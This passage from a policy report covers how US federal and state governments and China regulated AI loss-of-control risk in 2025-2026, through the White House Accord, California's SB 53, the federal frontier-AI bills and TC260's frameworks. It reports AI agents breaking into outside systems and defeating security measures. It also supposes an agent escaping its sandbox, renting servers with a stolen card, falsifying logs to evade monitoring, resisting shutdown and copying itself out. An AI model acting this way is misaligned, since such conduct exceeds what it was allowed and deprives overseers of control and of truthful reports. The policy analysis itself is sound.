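After the plan, the administration continued to describe AI as a race. In the November 2025 order launching the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in science, Trump described the US as being in "a race for global technology dominance" (text in Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission*). Meanwhile, CAISI's new director lost the job within days of arriving in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

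By then models had become good enough at hacking to worry the White House. A draft order on the subject leaked on 22 May (Pompilio 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*), and Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June as Executive Order 14409. In a change that mattered to companies, the final order cut the government's preview of new models from 90 days to 30, according to giga.law's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models*.

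The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is an order mostly about defence against cyberattacks. In it, Trump gave several agencies 30 days to strengthen government networks, and the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse where companies and officials could find software flaws and distribute fixes. He also told the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

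Under the part on frontier models, a developer can ask the government whether its model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. If the model is covered, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The developer and the government can then choose partners, such as hospitals, that will get the model early and fix flaws in their systems.

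Every step is voluntary for the developer. Trump added that nothing in this part authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Biden's definition listed weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of human control, while the new order counts only advanced cyber capabilities. It would not cover a model that regularly deceived its overseers but was mediocre at hacking. The instruction to prosecutors targets people who use AI to commit crimes, so it does not fit an AI agent that breaks into a system on its own.

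The order also moved the key decision away from CAISI. It does not name the center, and it includes NIST only among the bodies that the responsible agencies must consult. The move makes sense for hacking, the danger the order addresses, because the NSA knows far more about it. But it left no agency clearly responsible for the danger the order omits.

### The White House Accord

Misalignment became harder to omit over the summer, when AI agents from several US companies broke into outside systems. On 29 September Trump and company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the EU's Code of Practice, were not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should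 set up:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

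The first layer includes a clause on incidents like those of the summer, under which companies should ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. This behavior counts as misalignment because it requires no malicious user. The clause also applies during training, so it covers unreleased models, where EU law is weakest. On paper, the Accord addresses misalignment more directly than the Action Plan or the June order.

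The Accord is much weaker on what happens after a failure is found. Suppose an agent in training breaks into a supplier's server and the company's monitoring software misses it. The internal team discovers the break-in a week later, the outside auditor confirms that the software was faulty, and both report to the board committee. If the committee decides to repair the software and continue training, the company has done what the Accord asks. None of the four layers involves telling the government or the supplier. The Accord also sets no threshold at which the company must stop, whereas in Seoul companies had at least promised to set such thresholds for themselves.

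The company could ignore the auditor without penalty, because the Accord is voluntary and created no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". ABC News reported in November that his administration had not explained how it would monitor whether companies kept their commitments.

The signatories wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, and they agreed to meet regularly to set standards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that even those present read the document differently. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, spoke as if the matter were settled, announcing that companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

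### "Super intelligence"

Trump signed another order the same day, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. A week earlier he had told the UN General Assembly that the new term was "much more accurate". The order's stated reason, as Hendrix quotes it, is that the term better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", with no mention of danger.

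Though partly cosmetic, the change makes policy on loss of control harder to write and follow. Researchers have long reserved "superintelligence" for the systems they most fear losing control of. The new usage also covers spam filters, so officials who want to propose rules for the more dangerous systems will need another word for them. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition and that Trump asked Congress to write the term into law.

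Agencies have complied with the order, sometimes by changing much older documents. NASA now calls the introduction to AI it put online in 2024 *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024). Anyone who searches federal documents for "AI" to see how often they mention its risks will now miss some of the newest documents.

### The Force and the twice-renamed center

Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). By early November the White House said that Trump had formally established it.

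The Force's job is to implement the Accord with the six companies. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. Clayton knows this model well from having chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US financial markets. In those markets, stockbrokers answer to FINRA, an industry-run body that can fine them or expel them from the business.

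FINRA is strong because the law generally requires brokers to join it and because the SEC approves its rules and supervises it. An AI equivalent would have neither advantage unless Congress passed a law providing them. Without one, if the organization suspended a developer for ignoring its auditor, the developer could leave and keep training models. Self-regulation could still achieve something without a law, for example if the government bought AI only from members in good standing.

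CAISI was also renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). As of early November, the head of NIST was its acting director and its annual budget was $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office, although the center is part of the Commerce Department. Some critics fear political staff could tone down the center's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money.

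The center had also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It has since published some guidance. On 24 November it asked for comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" usually means how much a model helps a person with a task such as making a weapon, so the center still seems to be working on misuse. But the public cannot learn from guidance on methods whether a particular model is safe, as it could from the earlier reports.

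### What the president says about control

Trump has fairly consistently wanted companies, rather than governments, to control their AI systems. He asked for "tremendous self-policing" at the signing of the Accord, and on the same day promised not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to outdo the Industrial Revolution. He has also asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on the risks, so he has not dismissed them.

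Trump made a more sweeping remark in China, according to a critic. Karen Kornbluh, a former US ambassador to the OECD, wrote at the end of November in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) that he had said the US opposes "anything to control" the technology. She quotes only those three words, which could refer to an international agreement, domestic regulation or both. The difference matters because a president who rejects a treaty with China might still accept a reporting duty at home. The remark fits what he has said elsewhere, but it is weak evidence of a new position.

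### The administration's case

The argument starts from rivalry with China. "Whoever wins Super Intelligence wins," Trump said in September, and he doubted there would be a second place. The government's website on the subject, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, makes almost the same promise as the Action Plan, that the country with the largest ecosystem will set global standards and "reap the economic and security rewards". If that is right, a rule that delays American developers by six months has a serious drawback even if it also prevents some accidents, because a Chinese company may use the time to catch up.

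The administration also distrusts regulation in general. In the opening lines of the June order, Trump attributed American leadership in AI to the industry's talent and to a refusal to burden it with rules. Vance had made the same case in Paris, and on the day of the Accord he praised working with companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

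The third part of the case is that companies are best placed to police themselves. They have the models, the computing power and most of the people who understand both. A federal inspector working from last year's checklist might spend weeks on dangers that engineers had already dealt with, and miss new ones. Companies also have commercial reasons to be careful. Jensen Huang of NVIDIA said at the signing that "safety is how trust is earned", and a hospital, for example, is unlikely to buy an agent known to have broken into other people's systems.

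This is a reasonable case against slow or rigid rules, and it partly explains why the June order is voluntary. It is a weaker case for having no duties at all. Reporting a break-in to the government would take a developer a few days of work, which would hardly decide a race with China. And the government lacks expertise partly because it spends so little on it.

### The critics' case

Kornbluh argues that the country has already tried self-regulation and seen the results. The industry promised to police itself in Seoul in 2024 and at the White House in 2026, and between those promises its AI agents broke into outside systems. Carmakers, banks and drug companies have to follow safety rules, and the makers of hazardous products face stricter ones, but AI companies write their own. She also points out that when Trump finally threatened to use a federal agency, in late November, he wanted the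 SEC to make "Super Intelligence" the technology's mandatory name.

The Associated Press similarly compared AI testing with car safety testing. Government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the results and set national standards, while CAISI tested models only by agreement with their developers and had stopped publishing its findings.

Kornbluh contrasts the center's $10 million with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs, but that agency reviews thousands of products, while only a handful of companies build frontier models. The British institute, which has a much larger budget than the center, is a fairer comparison. The car analogy is limited because engineers know what a safe crash looks like, and nobody has an equally reliable test for misalignment. Lawmakers should therefore be careful about setting a pass mark, but the lack of a reliable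 test doesn't justify keeping test results secret.

The critics' strongest question is who would notice if a company broke its promises. Under the Accord, that would be the company's own staff, an auditor and some of its directors. They may be conscientious, but outsiders have no way to check.

### Before and after January 2025

On the five levels, the executive's record on loss of control looks like this:

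| Level | October 2023 to January 2025 | Since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Named | In the definition of dual-use models | As a research problem in the Action Plan and as "alignment" in the Accord |
| Assigned | To the US AI Safety Institute | To DARPA and partners for research; otherwise to no agency explicitly |
| Funded | Part of up to $10 million for the institute | Part of $10 million for the center, plus any DARPA research |
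| Required | Reports of safety tests | Nothing |
| Enforced | No public case | No public case |

The largest change is at the fourth level, where a weak duty on companies ended. They had to report what they knew but never had to hold back a model. Biden created the duty by executive order, which made it easy to remove, and it lasted less than 15 months. Funding changed least. Congress had set aside up to $10 million for the institute in 2024, already little for a body meant to test the world's most advanced models.

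Misuse has kept more of its earlier priority than misalignment has. The June order sets deadlines for agencies to protect their networks and gives the NSA a benchmark to run, and prosecutors can use existing laws against hackers. Competition has the broadest support of the three. Trump has sped up permits for data centers, promoted exports of American chips and models, and brought 15 federal agencies into the Genesis Mission.

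## How have the US Congress and the states treated loss of control?

Congress has passed no law on loss of control. Three states have passed laws on frontier AI, and California's explicitly covers loss of control. It requires companies to publish safety plans and report certain incidents, but no state official can use it to stop a model. Since September 2026, members of Congress and California's governor have proposed rules that would give government this power. Some of the proposals would also limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research to build more capable systems, which then do the same.

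### What California's law requires

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. He asked a group of researchers for advice, and in September 2025 he signed a milder law, Senate Bill 53. Its requirements took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026), a review of a proposed ballot initiative on frontier AI companies.

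SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold Biden had used. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers AI systems acting on their own more broadly than people misusing them. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model can contribute in three ways. It can give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It can evade the control of its developer or user. Or, with no meaningful human oversight, it can carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Only the help with weapons is plainly misuse. If a gang had a model write attack code but directed every step itself, the attack would probably fall outside the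 definition, however much damage it caused.

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that sets out its thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators and its protection of model files. This is close to what companies promised in Seoul, and the developer still picks its own thresholds. But the law requires it to follow the framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

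The framework must also cover models that the developer uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer sends the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of these internal risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. EU law is weakest on unreleased models, so California's law is stronger here, at least as written. When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments.

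SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

- theft of a model's files, or tampering with them, that leads to death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

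If an agent left its sandbox, rented servers with a stolen credit card and ran for a week before engineers found it, but nobody was hurt, the company would have no duty to report a loss of control. If the agent also falsified its logs to hide from the monitoring software, the company might have to report the deception, but only if it judged that the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The clause on deception is still unusual because it can apply to a warning sign before anyone is harmed, whereas the EU's definition of a serious incident depends mostly on harm.

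Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the emergency office, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion could face a penalty of up to 0.01 percent of that revenue for one violation of SB 53, while the EU's maximum fine is 3 percent.

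### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to remove the ban and bring the law close to California's.

New York's RAISE Act still differs from California's SB 53 in some ways. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. It also creates a dedicated office in the state's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after SB 53.

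*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a conservative-leaning think tank in Washington, counts Illinois as the third state with such a law. It says all three laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's version matters most because so much of the industry is there. Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) says the state has 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance across the country and abroad.

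### The attempts to override state law

Under the US Constitution, Congress can override state laws, a power called preemption. Supporters of preemption say that developers cannot follow 50 sets of rules and that the burden would slow the US in its race with China. Opponents reply that Congress would be removing the only binding rules without replacing them.

The broadest attempt to block state AI laws came in May 2025, when the House of Representatives voted to bar states from enforcing most of them for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. In December 2025, after another attempt in Congress had failed, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered onerous. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law,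 so the laws stayed in place.

Supporters of preemption then offered federal rules in exchange. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published in June. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. The bill's uniform national standards were meant to avoid a patchwork of state regulations, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

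By the end of 2026, the leading federal bills had dropped the idea of overriding stronger state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set minimum federal standards that states may exceed. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, an issue of the AI newsletter Transformer, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report that neither this bill nor its two main rivals would override stronger state laws, which they call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

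The complaint that state AI laws form a patchwork has only some merit so far, because a company that complies with California's SB 53 has already done much of what New York requires. The complaint would be stronger if California restricted a kind of research that Texas allowed.

### Four federal bills

Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in Congress in September, some meant to regulate the industry and some to help it grow. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that eleven had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor. Four bills deal most directly with dangerous frontier models, and none has become law.

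| Bill | How it covers loss of control | Before release | Who tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025) | Names loss of control and scheming | Developers must take part in a federal testing programme | Energy Department |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan, revised November 2026) | Adds recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent organizations |
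| MONITOR Act (Schiff, 2026) | Lets the government refuse dangerous models | Government approval | Independent organizations |
| SAFE AI Act (draft, 2026) | Allows limits on the pace of development and minimum levels of human oversight | Tests against government standards, also before internal use | Government evaluators inside companies |

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, the month Newsom signed SB 53. The bill uses the very broad definition of loss of control that Stix and colleagues criticized, but that definition also includes serious cases, such as a system that subverts its own shutdown mechanism. It also lists other dangers, including adversaries turning AI into a weapon and threats to critical infrastructure.

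The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up the testing programme. A developer that released an advanced model without taking part in it would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to propose ways for the government to manage superintelligence, potentially including nationalization.

The other three bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The original version required audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that varied by developer size. In August, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for language on containment, meaning measures that keep a model inside its test environment (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes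 for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Trahan's revision in November added the category for recursive self-improvement, so developers would have to treat it as a possible cause of catastrophe.

Senator Adam Schiff of California proposes a licensing system that would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach, which is officially voluntary. Licensing releases is a good way to keep a dangerous model off the market, but it does less about a model that a company uses only in its own research, which is where recursive self-improvement would happen.

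The SAFE AI Act would fill this gap. Its sponsors are the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy. Jacobs's office announced it on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and the sponsors published a discussion draft about two weeks later. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties. This would help victims of a misaligned agent, who might struggle to sue under existing law.

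The draft would let CAISI, the federal testing center, require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing frontier models. For example, a developer might have to declare that its next model would use no more than three times the computing power of its last one, and then keep to that limit. The center could also require a set level of meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. They consider the draft the strongest of the three but worry about its timing. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, they would take effect in September 2028.

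Other members of Congress want to go further. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). By November, a growing number of members were calling for bans on recursive self-improvement.

### California's plan for shutdowns and caps

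In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, Newsom issued an executive order that cited both apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI and agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat security measures. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, including the "kill switch" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). That month he also signed two laws that create a framework for independent organizations to assess AI systems and a state registry of AI auditors.

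The order led the state's Government Operations Agency to publish a report on 18 November. The report's four outside advisers included Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who works on AI alignment and regulation, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes the main recommendations. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more incidents and prepare verified ways to shut their models down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

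The state would also gain the power to "cap" the development and use of recursive self-improvement. Newsom's office says leaving it unchecked could cause "a loss of human visibility into and control of AI technology development". This concern is broader than losing control of a single model, because people might still be able to switch off every system in a laboratory but no longer understand the research well enough to know when they should.

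The report's plan would let the state act on risks that it mostly only learns about under SB 53. The recommendations have no legal force, but Xavier Becerra, who won the election to succeed Newsom, promised to work with the legislature on them from January. He said that AI developers "do not get to grade their own safety", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Safety groups were enthusiastic, and AVERI, a nonprofit working on frontier AI auditing, wanted Newsom to call a special session of the legislature or use his existing powers rather than wait.

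Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised the plan for including a ban on recursive self-improvement, while Newsom's office refers to a power to cap it. The cap could be set at zero, but the state would have to decide that later.

State senator Josh Becker introduced the first bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December, the opening day of the new session. Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups sponsored it. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would limit the share of computing power that leading developers can devote to recursive self-improvement and make them wait before using a new model internally to train others. The Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving labs, which he did not name.

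### Can a law define recursive self-improvement?

A cap or a ban must define what it covers, which is hard because AI already does much of the everyday work of building AI. Ben Lorica, a data scientist who is wary of new regulation, raises this problem in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026). Lorica distinguishes between a system that makes one limited improvement and a system that improves the process that produces further improvements, then asks whether a ban would cover a coding agent that speeds up a company's training software, or an agent that runs experiments and picks the best results.

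Newsom's office defines recursive self-improvement as a scenario in which a model "can design its own successor without human input". This is too narrow to work as a legal test. A model could choose the experiments, write the code, select the training data and decide when the training is finished, and an engineer could approve the final plan after reading it for ten minutes. The company could then claim that the engineer's approval was human input, so the definition doesn't apply. But removing the words "without human input" would make the definition far too broad, because almost every frontier developer now uses AI to write code for its next model.

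Legislators have tried to avoid this problem by regulating things that are easier to measure. Becker's bill uses computing power as its measure, and the SAFE AI Act would let officials limit the growth of capabilities or the resources that go into new models. In principle, officials could apply such limits without deciding whether a person or an AI had the decisive idea in an experiment.

To apply a cap on computing power for recursive self-improvement, someone has to judge which computing jobs count. A company could label an experiment as safety research, and some experiments are both safety research and self-improvement research. Becker's bill would have independent evaluators check companies' monthly reports on how they divide their computing power, which should make blatant mislabelling harder. A cap on the share of computing power also allows more self-improvement research as a company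 adds chips. Under a 20 percent cap, a company that doubles its chips from one million to two million could use 400,000 for this research instead of 200,000. The quarterly reviews could correct for this, but only if officials lower the cap about as fast as companies add chips.

Another approach is to regulate the point at which a company starts using a new model to help develop its successor. Lorica finds this more practical in principle, but asks who would set the criteria and who would judge whether a model is safe enough for the job. The SAFE AI Act gives both tasks to the government, but the evaluators would still need a reliable test for misalignment, and none exists.

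Lorica's objection is strong against a one-sentence ban but weaker against rules that combine a measurable trigger with a regulator's judgment. The EU already regulates systemic risk this way, with a computing threshold that companies can contest and officials can supplement with other factors. A similar rule for recursive self-improvement might require developers to report when AI agents used more than a certain amount of computing power on model research, and let officials decide how to respond. Officials would misjudge some borderline cases, but waiting for a perfect definition is also risky if the research speeds up in the meantime, as METR's findings at Anthropic suggest it is doing.

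### What could pass

Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 elections. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) argue that voters' dislike of unchecked AI probably helped them win, though few people chose a candidate for that reason alone. They expect the party to divide over AI, because the winners agree on little. Bills that have not passed by the time the new Congress meets in January 2027 will expire, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

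A bill would then need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. Trump has promised not to stifle the technology and prefers self-policing under the White House Accord, so he may well veto any strict bill. The Democrats could not override a veto without many Republican votes. So far the SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, and Obernolte has not joined the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan has said the two of them are still talking.

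The industry is also divided. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, while OpenAI asked Newsom in 2025 to let companies satisfy state rules by following federal or European ones. In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it had been showing lawmakers its own draft of a federal bill, which would override some state laws. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Registered evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department.

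The numbers match California's, but SB 53 uses them to determine which dangers a company has to plan for, while Anthropic's draft uses them to limit when the government may intervene. If a model repeatedly tried to copy itself out of a laboratory, officials might agree that it was dangerous and still be unable to show that mass casualties were imminent. Anthropic calls the proposals "sensible policies". Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

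The states may act faster than Congress. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write that the prospects for a federal law within a few months "look grim", though far from hopeless, and that the states are the best bet for quick and decisive action. Transformer's writers openly want strict rules, but California's politics support their assessment. Democrats control the legislature, and the next governor has already backed the plan. The main obstacle may be time, since an ordinary California law passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028 unless two-thirds of the legislature voted to make it urgent. Trump's task force could also challenge a cap in court, arguing that one state should not decide how fast a national industry develops.

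### Law and proposals on the five levels

The states have reached the fourth level with their laws. California's law names loss of control, requires large developers to plan for it and sends incident reports to the state's emergency office. Funding is the least certain level. Becker said the cost of the independent evaluation in his bill had not yet been worked out.

California has begun enforcement, but mostly under laws other than SB 53. Bonta's office has sued OpenAI over the summer's break-ins. He says his office is also monitoring compliance with SB 53, but no penalties under that law have been reported so far.

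Congress has named loss of control in bills and given the federal testing center a small budget, but no federal AI law requires developers to address the risk. Congress's proposals, none of which has passed, would reach the fourth level and allow officials to reach the fifth. They are good evidence of how much some members worry about loss of control.

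## How do China and other Asian governments weigh these risks?

China has had binding national rules on generative AI since 2023, but they mostly regulate the content AI services produce. Since 2024, Chinese officials and their advisers have also written about the risk of losing control of AI, in non-binding guidance. President Xi Jinping raised that risk with Trump twice in the autumn of 2026. Elsewhere in Asia, South Korea has put a broad duty on developers of the largest models, while Singapore and Japan have relied on research and voluntary guidance.

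### The last of 26 risks

China's most detailed official text on AI risk is the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), which lists 26 risks, some inherent in the technology and others arising from its use. The framework comes from TC260, a committee that writes many of China's technical standards and works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet and AI regulator.

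The last of the 26 risks TC260 listed is AI "becoming uncontrollable in the future". It warned that systems could acquire outside resources, copy themselves, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. TC260 put this under "ethical risks", with discrimination and changing views on employment and childbearing. Less than four months earlier, ministers meeting in Seoul had described some of the same behaviour in a statement that China did not join.

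The remedy proposed for uncontrollable AI is a better guide to its priority than its place on the framework's list of risks. A table at the end of the framework pairs each risk with technical measures, and the only one for uncontrollable AI is that systems in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive fields should have efficient emergency controls. Such controls might help a power company shut down a faulty system, but they would do little about a model that copied itself out of a laboratory. The framework proposes more measures on weapons, calling for developers to keep sensitive nuclear, biological and chemical data out of training, remove features that people could abuse, and trace how customers use their systems.

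The framework also treats competition as a safety risk. It warns that "certain countries" may use export restrictions to disrupt the supply of chips, software and tools, which looks like a reference to US chip controls. Its principles include giving priority to "the innovative development of AI".

### What changed in the second version

TC260 and China's computer emergency response center released a new version on 15 September 2025. Its drafters gave loss of control a much larger role, according to Sheehan and Singer (2025) in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. A new appendix on trustworthy AI begins with human control, calling for people to "retain the final decision-making authority" at critical stages. The drafters also suggest "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

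They still describe loss of control as a future risk. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, quotes them as writing that a sudden leap in intelligence "cannot be excluded", and that AI systems might then copy themselves and compete with humans for control.

| Concern | First version, 2024 | Second version, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A future risk, with one technical measure | The same risk, with a new principle on preventing it and emergency stops |
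| Misuse | Cyberattacks, crime and help with weapons | More on weapons, and on criminals adapting open models |
| Content | False or illegal content, threats to "ideological security", "cognitive warfare" | Still a central concern |
| Social stability | Changing views on employment, childbearing and education | Also falling demand for labour and emotional dependence on AI |

The phrase "loss of control" can mislead in these texts. In the second version, it also covers a form of misuse, because the drafters fear that terrorists could get weapons-related "knowledge and capabilities" from AI models. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing found no established definition of the term in Chinese writing on AI. In Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), they distinguish a system that fails to work according to rules or human wishes, which is close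 to misalignment, from people losing the ability to operate and manage it.

The second version also introduces five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that monitors Chinese standards, explains that the grade depends on how a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. This makes sense for products but may work badly for a frontier model used only by its developer's researchers, since the model could be highly intelligent and still rate low for scale.

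### Does anything binding follow?

Neither version is binding, but parts of them may become binding. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its guidance into standards and regulation much faster than the US does. Four months after the first version, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Some of the planned standards on labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. Ten days after the second version, TC260 invited organizations to help write a formal standard for grading risks.

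So far, however, China has written its binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content, as Sheehan and Singer point out. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard that took effect in November 2025, also deals mostly with training data and content. According to an introduction to the English translation, published by CSET, it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update their models.

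China's revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, commits the state to monitoring AI risks and strengthening safety supervision. The same article commits it to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure. The article states policy and sets no test that a model must pass. China's rules require a company that offers a chatbot to the public to keep forbidden content out of its answers and label the images it makes, but none specifically requires the company to check whether the model would resist being shut down.

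### A safety institute without a laboratory

Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the country's counterpart to the state AI institutes, around the time of the Paris summit in February 2025. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, call its emergence a pivotal moment for the governance of frontier AI in China. But CnAISDA is a network of existing universities and laboratories rather than a single government body with its own large testing staff, like the British institute. It has mostly represented China in discussions abroad.

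CnAISDA may also lose its diplomatic role. In July 2025 the Chinese government proposed a global AI cooperation organization. Geopolitechs' commentary *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that this organization would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance.

### Growth at home, influence abroad

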